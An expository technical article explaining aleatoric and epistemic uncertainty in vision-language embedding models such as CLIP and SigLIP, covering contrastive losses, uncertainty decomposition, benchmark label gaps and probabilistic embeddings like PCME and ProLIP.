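# Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in pretrained vision-language embeddings

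## How image-text embeddings work and the two ways they can be uncertain

Vision-language models (VLMs) such as CLIP and SigLIP turn images and texts into points in one shared space, so that a program can compare a picture with a sentence by measuring how close their points are. People use them to search photographs by description and to sort images into categories that weren't fixed in advance. Each input becomes a single point, which doesn't show how uncertain the model is. When an image and a text match weakly, or several candidates tie, the cause may be ambiguity in the input (aleatoric uncertainty) or the model's lack of knowledge (epistemic uncertainty). The remedy depends on the cause. A vague query needs more precise wording, while an unfamiliar kind of image needs more training data or human review.

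### Two encoders and a sphere

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) introduced CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. One of its two neural networks, the image encoder, turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the other, the text encoder, does the same for a caption. A linear projection after each encoder brings the two lists to the same length.

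In the last step, normalisation, the program divides each list by its length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). The resulting vector is the embedding of the image or text. It has length one, so it lies on the surface of a hypersphere, a sphere in many dimensions. The dot product x·y of two embeddings x and y equals the cosine of the angle between them. This cosine similarity is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. It is the match score, and a CLIP-style model does nearly everything by comparing such scores.

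### Contrastive training

The encoders learn only from the record of which text accompanied which image, without category labels. At each step, the training program draws a batch of N pairs, embeds all the images and texts, and fills an N × N table with the cosine similarity between each image and each text. CLIP's batch held 32,768 pairs, so the table had just over a billion entries, of which 32,768 belonged to true pairs. The program then adjusts both encoders to raise the similarities of the true pairs and lower the others.

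The loss puts this into numbers. For image i, with embedding xᵢ and true caption yᵢ, it is

−log [ exp(t xᵢ·yᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(t xᵢ·yⱼ) ]

where the sum runs over all the captions in the batch. The fraction is a softmax: it turns a row of similarities into probabilities that add up to one, and the loss approaches zero as the true caption takes nearly all of the probability. A mirror-image term asks which image belongs to a given caption, and CLIP averages the two over the batch. Machine-learning papers often call this the InfoNCE loss.

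The multiplier t strongly affects the probabilities that the softmax produces. Cosines range only from −1 to 1, so a softmax over thousands of them would be almost flat without it. Radford and colleagues learned t along with the network's weights, starting it at about 14 (a "temperature", or 1/t, of 0.07) and capping it at 100. Suppose two captions have cosines of 0.30 and 0.28 with the same image. At t = 14 the softmax gives them 57% and 43%, and at t = 100 it gives them 88% and 12%. The embeddings are the same in both cases, so the apparent confidence depends on t as well as on the encoders.

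SigLIP, a later model from Google DeepMind, has the same two-encoder design but a different loss. *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) treats every entry of the table as a separate yes-or-no question. The probability that image x and text y belong together is 1 / (1 + exp(−t x·y − b)), where the bias b is also learned. With starting values of t = 10 and b = −10, a pair whose embeddings are at right angles begins with a match probability of about 0.00005, the right order of magnitude when one caption in some thirty thousand is the true one.

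Both losses assume that a text is unrelated to every image except its own. Zhai and colleagues call that assumption "usually noisy and imperfect", since a large batch of web captions can easily contain two that fit the same image.

### Classification and retrieval

After training, the two encoders can classify images without labelled examples of the task, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes one prompt per class, such as "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog". The text encoder embeds the prompts, the program multiplies each prompt's cosine with the image by t, and a softmax over the classes gives the probabilities. The predicted class is the one with the highest cosine. Radford and colleagues point out that training already involved this kind of task, since each batch amounts to a classification problem with 32,768 classes and one example of each.

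With this method, CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, the standard test with 1,000 categories, matching the original ResNet-50, which was trained on the benchmark's 1.28 million labelled images. Accuracy also depends on the wording of the prompts. Using "A photo of a {label}." instead of the class name alone added 1.3 percentage points on ImageNet, and averaging the embeddings of 80 different prompts per class added another 3.5.

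SigLIP classifies in much the same way. Its loss doesn't use a softmax, but *BiCLIP* (2026) notes that users typically apply one over the class scores at this stage. The bias b is the same for every class, so it cancels out of the softmax. The resulting probabilities compare the candidates with each other and don't show the yes-or-no probability that any one of them fits.

To retrieve images for a text query, the program ranks a collection of images by their cosine similarity to the query and returns the top of the list, which doesn't require probabilities. It retrieves texts for an image in the same way.

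### Ambiguity and ignorance

Nautiyal, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *GeoFlowVLM*, illustrate the two kinds of uncertainty with two cases. In the first, someone searches for "a pet" in a collection that contains a photograph of a cat and a photograph of a dog. Both photographs fit the query, so a model that ranked one far above the other would have learned something false. This uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from ambiguity in the input and more training data would not remove it. Upadhyay, Karthik and colleagues (2023), in *ProbVLM*, call image-text matching fundamentally ill-posed because one caption can be valid for many images and one image can have many valid captions.

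In the second case, someone gives a sketch of the same cat to a VLM whose training data held few sketches. A person recognises the cat at once, so the drawing is not ambiguous. But the encoder has had few examples from which to learn where such drawings belong on the sphere, so the embedding may land almost anywhere. This uncertainty is epistemic because it comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and adding captioned sketches to the training data would reduce it. The sketch is a simplified example. Radford and colleagues report weak zero-shot results for CLIP on satellite images, lymph-node tumour scans and German traffic signs, which are more realistic places to look for epistemic uncertainty.

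The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is much older than VLMs. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates it with two questions: will this coin land heads or tails, and does the Swahili word "kichwa" mean head or tail? Someone who knows no Swahili may be equally unsure about both, but they can look up the word in a dictionary, whereas they can only find out how the coin lands by tossing it.

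They add that "irreducible" always means irreducible within a fixed set-up. Adding a feature to the description of the input can separate two classes that overlapped before. For example, one class in a dataset of pet photographs is "boxer", which can mean a dog or an athlete. Radford and colleagues found that adding "a type of pet" to CLIP's prompts for that dataset worked well. The extra words remove an ambiguity that more training on the word alone could not. Aleatoric uncertainty therefore depends on the particular query, and users can often reduce it by adding detail.

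### Splitting the total

The most common way to quantify the two kinds of uncertainty starts from entropy, the standard measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. For a distribution p over possible answers y, the entropy is H(p) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), in bits. Entropy is 0 when one answer has probability 1, and 1 bit when two answers each have probability 1/2.

Now imagine many models instead of one, all of the same design and all consistent with the training data, but with different weights. Each gives its own probabilities for an input. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, split the uncertainty of such a collection in order to make better decisions with it, for example about which data to gather next. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*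 (2026) credits their work with formalising the split that is now standard:

total uncertainty = expected entropy + mutual information

The total is the entropy of the averaged prediction. The expected entropy is the average of the models' separate entropies. It represents the aleatoric part, which is the uncertainty that remains in a plausible model's prediction once its weights are fixed. The mutual information is the total minus the expected entropy, and it represents the epistemic part. It measures how much the models' predictions disagree or, equivalently, how much we would learn about which model is right by seeing the true answer. It cannot be negative, and with two possible answers it cannot exceed 1 bit.

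The table below illustrates the split with two options, "cat" and "dog". These are the two photographs in the collection for the query "a pet" and two class prompts for the sketch. In each row, half of the plausible models give the first pair of probabilities and half give the second.

| Cat/dog probabilities from the plausible models | Averaged prediction | Total (bits) | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
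|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 and 50/50 | 50/50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 80/20 and 20/80 | 50/50 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 99/1 and 1/99 | 50/50 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 100/0 and 50/50 | 75/25 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.31 |

The top row is the "a pet" case. Every plausible model gives the same even split, so learning that the user wanted the dog would not help show which model is better. The third row is the sketch, where each model gives one answer a probability of 0.99, but the models are evenly divided over which answer. Each model's entropy is −0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01, or about 0.08 bits. The average of their predictions is again an even split with an entropy of 1 bit, which leaves 0.92 bits for disagreement. Learning that the drawing shows a cat would be evidence against half of the models.

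The second row lies in between. The fourth comes from *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026), which works through a case with two models where one model's prediction is certain and the other's is uncertain. Real inputs mostly resemble these mixed rows. Researchers dispute whether mutual information should be called "epistemic". *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) cites a proof that it does not peak under complete ignorance, and *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) finds many competing definitions of all three quantities in the literature.

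### Why one score cannot reveal the cause

Three rows of the table have the same averaged prediction, 50/50, and the same total uncertainty, so a reader who sees only that prediction or its entropy cannot tell them apart. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of a coin. Someone who knows that the coin is fair gives heads a probability of 1/2, and so does someone who knows nothing about its bias and treats every bias as equally likely. The second person gets 1/2 by averaging over the possible biases, and the result doesn't show how little they know about the coin.

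A frozen CLIP model has only one set of weights, so there is no collection of models to average. Its softmax is the prediction of a single member of one row in the table. Given the sketch, that model might return 99/1, with an entropy of only 0.08 bits, while another training run could have returned 1/99 with the same entropy. Epistemic uncertainty shows up as disagreement between models, which a single model's softmax can't measure, so low softmax entropy is not evidence that epistemic uncertainty is low.

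High entropy isn't evidence of ambiguity either. If the sketch's embedding happens to be equally far from both prompts, a single model gives each prompt a probability of 50%, which is also the correct output for "a pet".

The raw cosine keeps some information that the softmax discards, but it can't distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty either. The softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so two classes at 0.30 each and two classes at 0.10 each produce the same even split, though a user could reasonably treat the lower pair as a warning. The cosine depends only on the angle between two points, which stays the same if both points rotate together around the sphere. A pair in a region crowded with training examples can therefore have the same score as a pair in an almost empty region. A middling cosine may mean that a vague text lies moderately close to a great many images,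 or that the encoder has placed an unfamiliar image poorly.

Calibration does not fix this. The usual technique, temperature scaling, chooses a new multiplier t so that stated confidence matches accuracy on average. Changing t makes all predictions sharper or all of them flatter, and a 50/50 prediction stays 50/50 at any value of t. *Post-hoc Probabilistic Vision-Language Models* (Baumann, Li and colleagues, 2024) therefore argues that calibration methods cannot capture epistemic uncertainty.

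A direct way to estimate CLIP's uncertainty would be to train several CLIP models and compare their outputs. Training the largest Vision Transformer version took 12 days on 256 graphics processors, and an ensemble of ten would need ten times as much computation. Ju, Nautiyal and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification for Pre-trained VLMs via Riemannian Flow Matching*, consider such ensembles too computationally demanding for models of this size. Most methods are therefore post-hoc, meaning they add an uncertainty estimate to a finished model, usually with the encoders frozen. The rankings and labels still come from the original cosine similarities, and the added score indicates when to trust them.

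### Two tests for an uncertainty score

The true uncertainty of a photograph is unknown, so researchers test an uncertainty score by checking whether it is high where the model makes mistakes. Two such tests are common in the VLM literature.

The first uses retrieval. Nautiyal and colleagues sort a dataset's queries by uncertainty score, divide them into ten equal bins and compute Recall@1, the share of queries whose top-ranked result is correct, within each bin. If the score works, recall should fall from the least uncertain bin to the most uncertain. On Flickr30k and MS-COCO, two collections of captioned photographs, a result is correct only if it is paired with the query, so each caption has one correct image and each image has five correct captions. On CUB-200 (birds) and Flowers-102, any item of the same species is correct.

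Spearman's rank correlation summarizes the ten values in one number. It compares the order of the bins by uncertainty with their order by recall. With n bins and no ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a bin's two ranks. The ideal value is −1, which means that recall falls at every step as uncertainty rises. If two neighbouring bins swap recall ranks, the value becomes −0.988, so a difference in the second decimal place can come from a single swap.

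Researchers usually also report R², which is 1 when the bins lie exactly on a straight line, and Upadhyay and colleagues combine S and R² into a single measure, −SR², which is ideally 1. None of these measures depends on how far recall falls. If recall falls in ten even steps, a drop from 61% to 60% gets the same perfect scores as a drop from 95% to 20%, though only the larger drop would help someone much in deciding which search results to distrust.

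The second test, selective classification, uses zero-shot labels. The evaluator sorts the test images by uncertainty, rejects the most uncertain 10%, then 20%, and so on up to 90%, and computes accuracy on the remaining images each time. Accuracy should rise with every cut, so the Spearman correlation between the rejected fraction and accuracy is +1 at best, the opposite sign from the retrieval test. Acc@90% is the accuracy on the least uncertain 10% of images, which is 1,000 of the 10,000 images per dataset in the tests by Nautiyal and colleagues.

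Results on ImageNet-Sketch, a benchmark of drawings, show why both numbers are needed. The correlation shows whether a score ranks images in the right direction, and Acc@90% shows how much a user gains by using the score. Ju and colleagues compared several scores on this benchmark with a frozen CLIP-style model. One score, from a mixture of Gaussian distributions fitted to a sample of embeddings from the LAION web collection, had a correlation of −1.00 and an Acc@90% of 43%. It ranked the drawings backwards, so each round of rejection removed images that the model labelled better than average. Monte Carlo dropout, which randomly switches off neurons, and a simple measure of how typical an embedding is both had a correlation of +1.00, but their Acc@90% values were 61% and 70%, respectively.

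Both tests count errors whatever their cause. Ambiguous queries and unfamiliar images both lower accuracy, so a score that mixes the two kinds of uncertainty can do well on either test. Nautiyal and colleagues use the retrieval test for their aleatoric score and selective classification for their epistemic one. This makes sense because many captions fit several images and unfamiliar images tend to get wrong labels, but a good result shows only that the score ranks errors. Scores meant to separate the two kinds of uncertainty can still be strongly correlated. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) split entropy into aleatoric and epistemic parts for ordinary image classifiers on ImageNet, and found rank correlations of at least 0.78 between the parts for all twelve methods they split this way.

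## How one-to-many matching makes the data ambiguous

### Where the ambiguity comes from

The query "a pet" fits both a cat and a dog because it leaves out the species. Most captions are vague to some degree, since a few words can't specify the breed, the pose, the lighting and the background. Images are ambiguous in the other direction, because a photograph records a whole scene and each person who describes it picks out different things. In MS-COCO, one photograph has the captions "A living room with some black furniture and a colorful rug" and "A dog laying on a leather sofa in a living room". In *Crisscrossed Captions*, Parekh, Baldridge and colleagues (2020) asked people to rate the similarity of image-caption and caption-caption pairs from 0 to 5. COCO images and their own captions averaged 4.85, but two captions of the same image averaged only 3.0. Both captions are usually true but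 often far from paraphrases, and CLIP has to place the image at one point close to both. Some later methods build on this asymmetry between texts and images, including the one proposed in *Exploiting the Asymmetric Uncertainty Structure of Pre-trained VLMs on the Unit Hypersphere* (Ju, Andersson and colleagues, 2025).

Chun and Russakovsky (2025) call this many-to-many matching "multiplicity" in *Multiplicity is an Inevitable and Inherent Challenge in Multimodal Learning*. They add that what counts as a match depends on the task. One user may want captions that name the main object, another may want every visible detail, and a third may want a guess at what happens next.

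Blur, cropping and occlusion create ambiguity by removing evidence from the image. *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users* (2023) found that blur lowered one CLIP model's zero-shot accuracy by about 11 percentage points and occlusion lowered it by 7.5. Only part of that drop is aleatoric. If a person can still recognise a blurred object, the image contains enough evidence to identify it, and training on more blurred photographs might help.

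### Unlabelled matches in MS-COCO

COCO's annotators described one image at a time, without considering which other images their captions might fit. The usual test split has 5,000 images and 25,000 captions, which makes 125 million possible pairs. The benchmark counts 25,000 of them as matches and all the others as errors.

Two projects looked for the missing matches. For Crisscrossed Captions (CxC), Parekh and colleagues first found pairs of images with similar captions and pairs of captions with similar images. People rated these pairs, and the researchers then paired the caption of one image with the other image. In all, they collected five ratings for each of 267,095 pairs, including image-image and text-text pairs. An image and a caption count as a match if their average rating is at least 3.

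Chun, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *ECCV Caption*, searched more directly. They took the top five matches from each of five models, including CLIP, for 1,261 images and 1,333 captions. Crowd workers judged 43,200 pairs and accepted 21,995 as matches, and the researchers then added the matches from CxC. The table compares the three sets of labels on the same queries. Its last column shows how well the COCO ranking of 25 models holds when the new labels replace the old ones, measured by Kendall's rank correlation (the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap).

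| Labels | Correct captions per image | Correct images per caption | Correlation with COCO's Recall@1 ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS-COCO | 5.0 | 1.0 | – |
| CxC | 7.1 | 1.4 | 1.00 |
| ECCV Caption | 17.9 | 8.5 | 0.65 |

Nearly all of COCO's own labels are correct, but they cover only 21% of the verified captions for an image and 14% of the verified images for a caption. These figures depend on the procedure, which would usually miss a correct image that none of the five models ranked in its top five. This makes the count of matches too low. But the researchers accepted "Partially YES" as well as "100% YES", which makes the count higher than it would be under a strict reading.

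### How the rankings changed

CxC's labels raised Recall@1 by about two points for the models Parekh and colleagues tested, and they did not change the ranking of Chun and colleagues' 25 models. ECCV Caption changed that ranking considerably, with a correlation of 0.65, which means that about one pair of models in six swapped places.

Chun and colleagues also replaced the Recall@1 metric with mAP@R. Recall@1 measures only whether the top result is correct, which is a poor summary when eight images are correct. For a query with R correct items, mAP@R is the sum of the precision at each position in the top R results that holds a correct item, divided by R. Suppose R is 8. A system that gets only the first result wrong has a Recall@1 of 0 and an mAP@R of 66%, while a system that gets only the first result right has a Recall@1 of 100% and an mAP@R of 12.5%. People who compared such lists strongly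 preferred the one with only the first result wrong.

With both the new labels and the new metric, the correlation with COCO's ranking falls to 0.39, or 0.47 if the COCO scores come from the easier 1,000-image version of the test. On COCO's Recall@1, the largest CLIP model scored 46% and PCME, an earlier model that represents each input as a distribution, scored 38%. On ECCV Caption's mAP@R, CLIP scored 28% and PCME scored 37%. PCME was trained on COCO captions and CLIP was not, so these scores don't isolate the effect of the two designs. PCME and a smaller CLIP were also among the five models used to propose candidates. Chun and colleagues used five because they found that the choice of proposing models can shift the rankings.

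### Missing labels and true ambiguity

When a model returns a correct image that the benchmark hasn't labelled as a match, the result is wrongly scored as an error, which further annotation would fix. Beňová, Gregor and Šimko (2026), in *It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve*, measured how many apparent errors are of this kind. They had people check what six models retrieved from SVO-Probes, a collection of about 13,000 images and 11,000 captions. The top result was correct for 6–21% of queries by the benchmark's labels and for 54–90% by the human labels. Most of the apparent errors were therefore missing labels, but 10–46% of the top results were wrong. On COCO, the share of top results counted as correct rose from 22–69% to 40–93% when a language model judged them.

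Newer benchmarks have the same defect. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports many unlabelled matches in a large synthetic benchmark for queries that contain a negation.

A query stays ambiguous even when every matching image is labeled. Suppose a caption fits eight images in a collection, and a model ranks those eight above everything else in random order. The model's expected Recall@1 is 1/8 if only one of the eight is labeled as a match, and 1 if all eight are. In both cases, someone who wants one particular image can't expect to find it ranked first.

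Missing labels affect the retrieval test for uncertainty scores, in which Recall@1 should fall as uncertainty rises. On COCO, part of that fall may occur because vague captions have more unlabelled matches, which are counted as errors. Chun and colleagues did find that images with higher PCME uncertainty had more verified captions. With complete labels, the trend could weaken or even reverse, because a vague query would have more correct matches. A good result on COCO is therefore reasonable evidence that a score tracks the number of plausible matches, but weaker evidence that it predicts real mistakes.

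Chun and Russakovsky argue that annotators can't label every matching pair. The number of possible pairs grows with the number of images multiplied by the number of captions, and a new caption such as "a photo" matches nearly every photograph already in the dataset. Annotators also disagree about what counts as a match. In Beňová and colleagues' study, annotators' chance-corrected agreement was 0.64–0.68, where 1 is perfect. Chun and Russakovsky accept that longer, more specific captions would reduce the problem, but they point out that several long captions can still fit one image, and that very specific captions may be less suitable for general uses such as zero-shot classification.

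### What unlabelled matches do in training

Contrastive training treats unlabelled matches as non-matches too. Take an image x whose batch contains K equally good captions, of which only y₁ carries the label. Let pⱼ be the softmax probability of caption j. Apart from the factor t, each training step moves the image's embedding in the direction

y₁ − Σⱼ pⱼ yⱼ

This pulls the image towards y₁ and pushes it away from every other caption in proportion to pⱼ. The unlabelled true matches have high probabilities, so the push away from them is among the strongest. The movement stops only when p₁ = 1, whereas a loss that counted all K matches would settle at a probability of 1/K for each. Four interchangeable photographs of a train at a station and their four captions form 16 valid pairs, but training treats 12 of them as wrong.

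These pushes need not separate the captions in the end. If chance decides which of the K valid captions carries the label, each will carry it equally often over many similar images. The average loss is then −(1/K) Σⱼ log pⱼ, summed over the K captions, which is exactly the loss that Chun and Russakovsky call ideal. It is lowest when each caption has probability 1/K. SigLIP's yes-or-no loss has a similar optimum, since only K of the K² valid pairs carry the label and the best match probability for each pair is therefore 1/K. Under both losses, the model's scores come to reflect the ambiguity, though a single point is an awkward way to represent it. *Probabilistic Language-Image Pre-training* (Chun, Kim and colleagues, 2024) notes that CLIP can at best place an ambiguous caption at a moderate distance from all the images it fits.

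The damage is worse when a model can memorise which caption went with which image. Chun and Russakovsky cite a case that fits this explanation. Enlarging the image encoder cut mAP@R from 40.0% to 20.2% with conventional training, but raised it from 40.1% to 42.1% with a method that allowed for several matches.

Training on hard negatives, meaning non-matches that closely resemble the true match, also raises the risk of treating real matches as non-matches. Kim, Shim and Lee (2025) found in *FALCON* that the closer the selected negatives were, the more of them were really matches. Filtering out these false negatives with another model can also fail, since up to 60% of the negatives were false when the threshold was badly chosen. Their alternative learns how hard the negatives should be for each example, and it improved several models, including SigLIP 2. In medicine, false negatives can be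 clinically meaningful. *SentZero* (2026) describes chest X-ray training in which a sentence about the same pathology counts as a non-match because it comes from another study.

Defenders of the usual approach can reply that CLIP became very capable despite these problems, and that more data may keep improving it. Chun and Russakovsky also expect scaling to raise average scores, but they claim that it doesn't remove the mismatch, and that the mismatch matters more as fewer errors remain.

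### Irreducible given what?

Aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible only relative to what is held fixed, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out. For a VLM there are at least three candidates: the image, its embedding and its match scores. If Y is the correct label, the average uncertainty about it can only grow along the way:

H(Y | image) ≤ H(Y | embedding) ≤ H(Y | match scores)

The encoder computes the embedding from the image, so the embedding can't contain more information about Y than the image does. For a fixed set of prompts, the same holds for scores computed from the embedding.

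Both steps lose information in practice. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) collected "CLIP-blind pairs", visibly different images whose CLIP embeddings have a cosine similarity above 0.95. The same pairs score below 0.6 in DINOv2, a model trained on images alone. Someone with only the CLIP embeddings could hardly tell the two images apart. Changing the encoder can recover some of this detail. *un²CLIP* (2025) reports that fine-tuning CLIP improved its accuracy on a benchmark of such pairs.

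Other detail is kept in the embedding but lost in the match score. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) used scenes full of green spheres and red cubes, and half of the scenes also contained a red sphere. Linear classifiers could detect the red sphere from CLIP's image embeddings, even though CLIP is poor at matching images to captions that depend on which object has which colour.

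The inequality holds only on average. *JUCAL* (2026) gives the example of a property that looks almost certain not to sell. Learning that it is a Park Avenue penthouse may bring the probability of a sale closer to 50%, which makes that one case more uncertain.

A post-hoc method that works only from frozen embeddings cannot recover detail that the encoder discarded, however many examples it has. The resulting uncertainty is aleatoric for that method, but epistemic for an engineer who can retrain the encoder. *Position* (2025), a paper about language-model agents, describes a similar dispute between two schools. One calls uncertainty aleatoric if the chosen class of models cannot resolve it, and the other does so only if no possible model could resolve it from the input.

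The kind of data matters as much as the amount. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) constructs a case in which more examples from the usual source leave the uncertainty unchanged, however many are added, while one example from another source removes it completely. By analogy, another billion captioned photographs might do little to improve how a VLM handles sketches. It is therefore safest to write "ambiguity given the image" or "ambiguity given the embedding" rather than "ambiguity" alone.

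### When contrastive learning can recover the ambiguity

If training pairs reflect ambiguity, a model might learn how ambiguous each input is without ambiguity labels. Kirchhof (2024), in *Uncertainties of Latent Representations in Computer Vision*, recalls being asked at a conference how he knew that the variances such models predict were correct. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Oh (2023), in *Probabilistic Contrastive Learning Recovers the Correct Aleatoric Uncertainty of Ambiguous Inputs*, answered that question with a proof for an idealised setting.

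In that setting, every image x comes from a hidden point z on a hypersphere that describes its content. Blur or cropping loses information, so several hidden points could have produced the same image. Their distribution given x has density

P(z | x) = C(κ) exp(κ μ·z)

This is a von Mises–Fisher distribution, the sphere's counterpart of a round bell curve. Its centre is μ, and C(κ) makes the density integrate to one. A larger κ means a tighter distribution and less ambiguity. The encoder predicts μ and κ for each image. The training loss, MCInfoNCE, draws points from the predicted distributions, computes the usual contrastive fraction for each draw, and takes the negative logarithm of the average.

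The loss provably reaches its minimum only when the predicted κ equals the true one for every image and the predicted centres are correct up to one rotation of the whole sphere. The proof first shows that, at the minimum, the model's probability that any two images form a positive pair must equal the true probability. That probability depends only on the angle between the two centres and on the two κ values, so matching it for all pairs requires the angles and κ values to be correct. Intuitively, a blurred image of an animal that could be a husky or a wolf is paired with huskies in some training examples and wolves in others, and a wide distribution fits those pairings best.

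The proof needs strong assumptions. The hidden points must be spread uniformly over the sphere, and each image's distribution must have the single-peaked form above. The spread of positive pairs around each other must be known, the number of negatives must be unlimited, and training must reach the global minimum.

Kirchhof and colleagues tested the result on synthetic data with known κ. The rank correlation between predicted and true κ was 0.82 for ambiguous inputs and 0.64 for clearer ones. The model was overconfident on the clearer inputs, partly because a finite number of draws biases the loss. The method still worked fairly well under some violations of its assumption about the true distributions. The rank correlation for their spread was 0.75 when the assumption held, 0.70 when the distributions were Gaussian, and 0.66 when they were Laplace. The order of the predictions was more reliable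 than their values, so they can be used to reject the most ambiguous inputs but not to state how ambiguous those inputs are.

On CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs with about fifty human labels each, predicted uncertainty had a rank correlation of 0.68 with how heavily the researchers had cropped an image, but only 0.29 with disagreement among the annotators. The researchers also used the cropping measure on validation data to decide which version of the model to keep, which favored the cropping result.

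None of this carries over directly to a frozen CLIP model. The experiments used only images and trained the encoder for the purpose, whereas a post-hoc method starts from embeddings that have already lost detail. CLIP's embeddings are also not uniform, and Nautiyal and colleagues note that they concentrate in narrow regions of the sphere. The single peak of a von Mises–Fisher distribution is another problem for text. "A pet" should have one peak near the cats and another near the dogs, but a single distribution would have to put its centre somewhere between them. Kirchhof and colleagues think their proof could be extended to several peaks, but leave that to future work.

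## Estimating ambiguity with a distribution around each embedding

A probabilistic embedding replaces CLIP's single point with a probability distribution over the embedding space. The centre of the distribution serves the same purpose as that point, and the width estimates aleatoric uncertainty. The distribution is narrow for a caption that fits few images and wide for one that fits many, such as "a pet". The model learns the centres and widths from the same image-text pairs.

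### How matching pairs determine a width

Chun, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Embeddings for Cross-Modal Retrieval*, introduced PCME, which they believe was the first model to do this for images and text together. Its encoders output two lists of numbers for each input, a mean μ and a variance σ² for every dimension, and these define a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in each dimension). To compare an image with a caption, the program draws J points from each distribution and averages the following probability over all J² pairs of draws:

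s(−a‖v − t‖ + b)

v and t are the drawn points, s is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability, and a and b are learned. The loss is the negative logarithm of the average for a true pair, and the negative logarithm of one minus the average for a non-match.

For a true pair, most of the gradient goes to the draws that already lie close together, and distant draws add little to the loss as long as at least one pair of draws is close. So if several images could go with a caption, spreading the draws over all of them gives a lower loss than placing them all near one. Training can also shrink the variances to zero, so PCME adds a penalty for departing from a standard Gaussian, which has variance 1. Later models of this family keep the penalty. The absolute size of a variance therefore depends partly on the weight the designers gave the penalty, and comparing variances between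 inputs is more informative.

Sampling is expensive, since seven draws per input require 49 distances for every pair. Chun (2023), in *Improved Probabilistic Image-Text Representations*, replaced it with an exact formula in PCME++, a model that starts from CLIP's weights and continues training on COCO:

d = ‖μᵥ − μₜ‖² + Σ(σᵥ² + σₜ²)

The sum is over the dimensions, and d is the average squared distance between a random draw from the image's distribution and one from the caption's. The match probability is s(−a·d + b).

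A short calculation shows how ambiguity enters the variances. For a group of nearly identical image-caption pairs with the same means, the best match probability is the fraction p of pairs that carry the label "match", just as with SigLIP's loss. Reaching it requires

d = (b − log(p / (1 − p))) / a

A smaller p requires a larger d, and if the means stay fixed, only larger variances can increase d. COCO's unlabelled matches create many such groups. The new distance includes the sum of the two widths, whereas the better-known Wasserstein distance includes their difference, so the widths of two equally wide distributions add nothing to it. In a two-dimensional toy problem, Chun found that ambiguous points had 1.82 times the variance of clear ones with the new distance, but only 1.04 times with the Wasserstein distance.

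However, a weakness of the formula for d is that it contains only the total variance of the image and caption. Training can reach the same d by widening the image's distribution, widening the caption's distribution or moving the means apart. A single pair isn't enough to determine which of these is right, and even over many pairs, an input's variance acts only as one number that lowers all its match probabilities.

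### Are texts really more ambiguous than images?

ProLIP, a larger model of the same kind, shows how much this freedom matters. Chun and colleagues trained it from scratch on about a billion image-text pairs from the web. It reached 74.6% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, against 73.5% for a CLIP model that had seen as many training samples, so distributions need not cost accuracy. Each ProLIP encoder receives one extra input, an "uncertainty token", and its output gives the logarithms of the variances. The token adds about 0.3 million parameters to a model of 150 million, where the extra layers in PCME++ would add about 20 million. The loss is SigLIP's, with the cosine replaced by

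μᵥ·μₜ − ½ Σ(σᵥ² + σₜ²)

With this loss alone, the learned widths were often counterintuitive. A caption such as "photo" should cover every photograph, but its distribution was sometimes too narrow to do so. Chun and colleagues therefore added an inclusion loss. For two distributions with densities p₁ and p₂, it uses the quantity

H = log ∫ p₁² p₂ − log ∫ p₁ p₂²

Squaring a density emphasises its peak, so H is positive when a narrow p₁ lies inside a wide p₂, and negative when the roles are reversed. The loss is −log s(cH), where c is a positive constant, so it decreases as H increases. One version of the term pushes each image's distribution inside its caption's. Another pushes the distribution of a complete input inside that of a copy with 75% of its content masked, since the copy contains less information and its distribution should be wider.

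The researchers tested the two versions in smaller training runs:

| Inclusion terms in the loss | Average image variance | Average text variance | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.328 | 0.075 | 37.4% |
| Image inside its caption | 0.008 | 0.232 | 36.8% |
| Original inside masked copy | 0.332 | 0.061 | 37.5% |
| Both | 0.009 | 0.225 | 37.0% |

Images had more than four times the variance of texts without the first term, but texts had more than twenty times the variance of images with it. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point, so the training pairs are about equally compatible with either result. The finished model therefore treats text as more ambiguous because its designers assumed, with good reason, that it is, and not because the model learned this from the pairs.

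Chun and colleagues point out that an image's ambiguity also depends on how people caption it. A crowded picture will have a wider distribution than a simple one if each caption picks out one object, but the simple picture's may be wider if every caption lists everything shown. In ProLIP, images of objects on plain white backgrounds, such as a clock or a book, had the widest distributions. A web caption for such an image might give the product's name, a description or the title on the cover.

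A wide distribution does not always mean that the model is likely to mislabel the image. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the correlation between ProLIP's image uncertainty and its accuracy was −0.98, so accuracy fell as uncertainty rose. On ImageNet the correlation was +0.98. ProLIP misclassified the images with the narrowest distributions most often, so rejecting those with the widest would have discarded the ones it classified best. Chun and colleagues explain that a cluttered scene tends to have a specific caption but is hard to assign to one class, while a product photograph has many possible captions and one obvious class.

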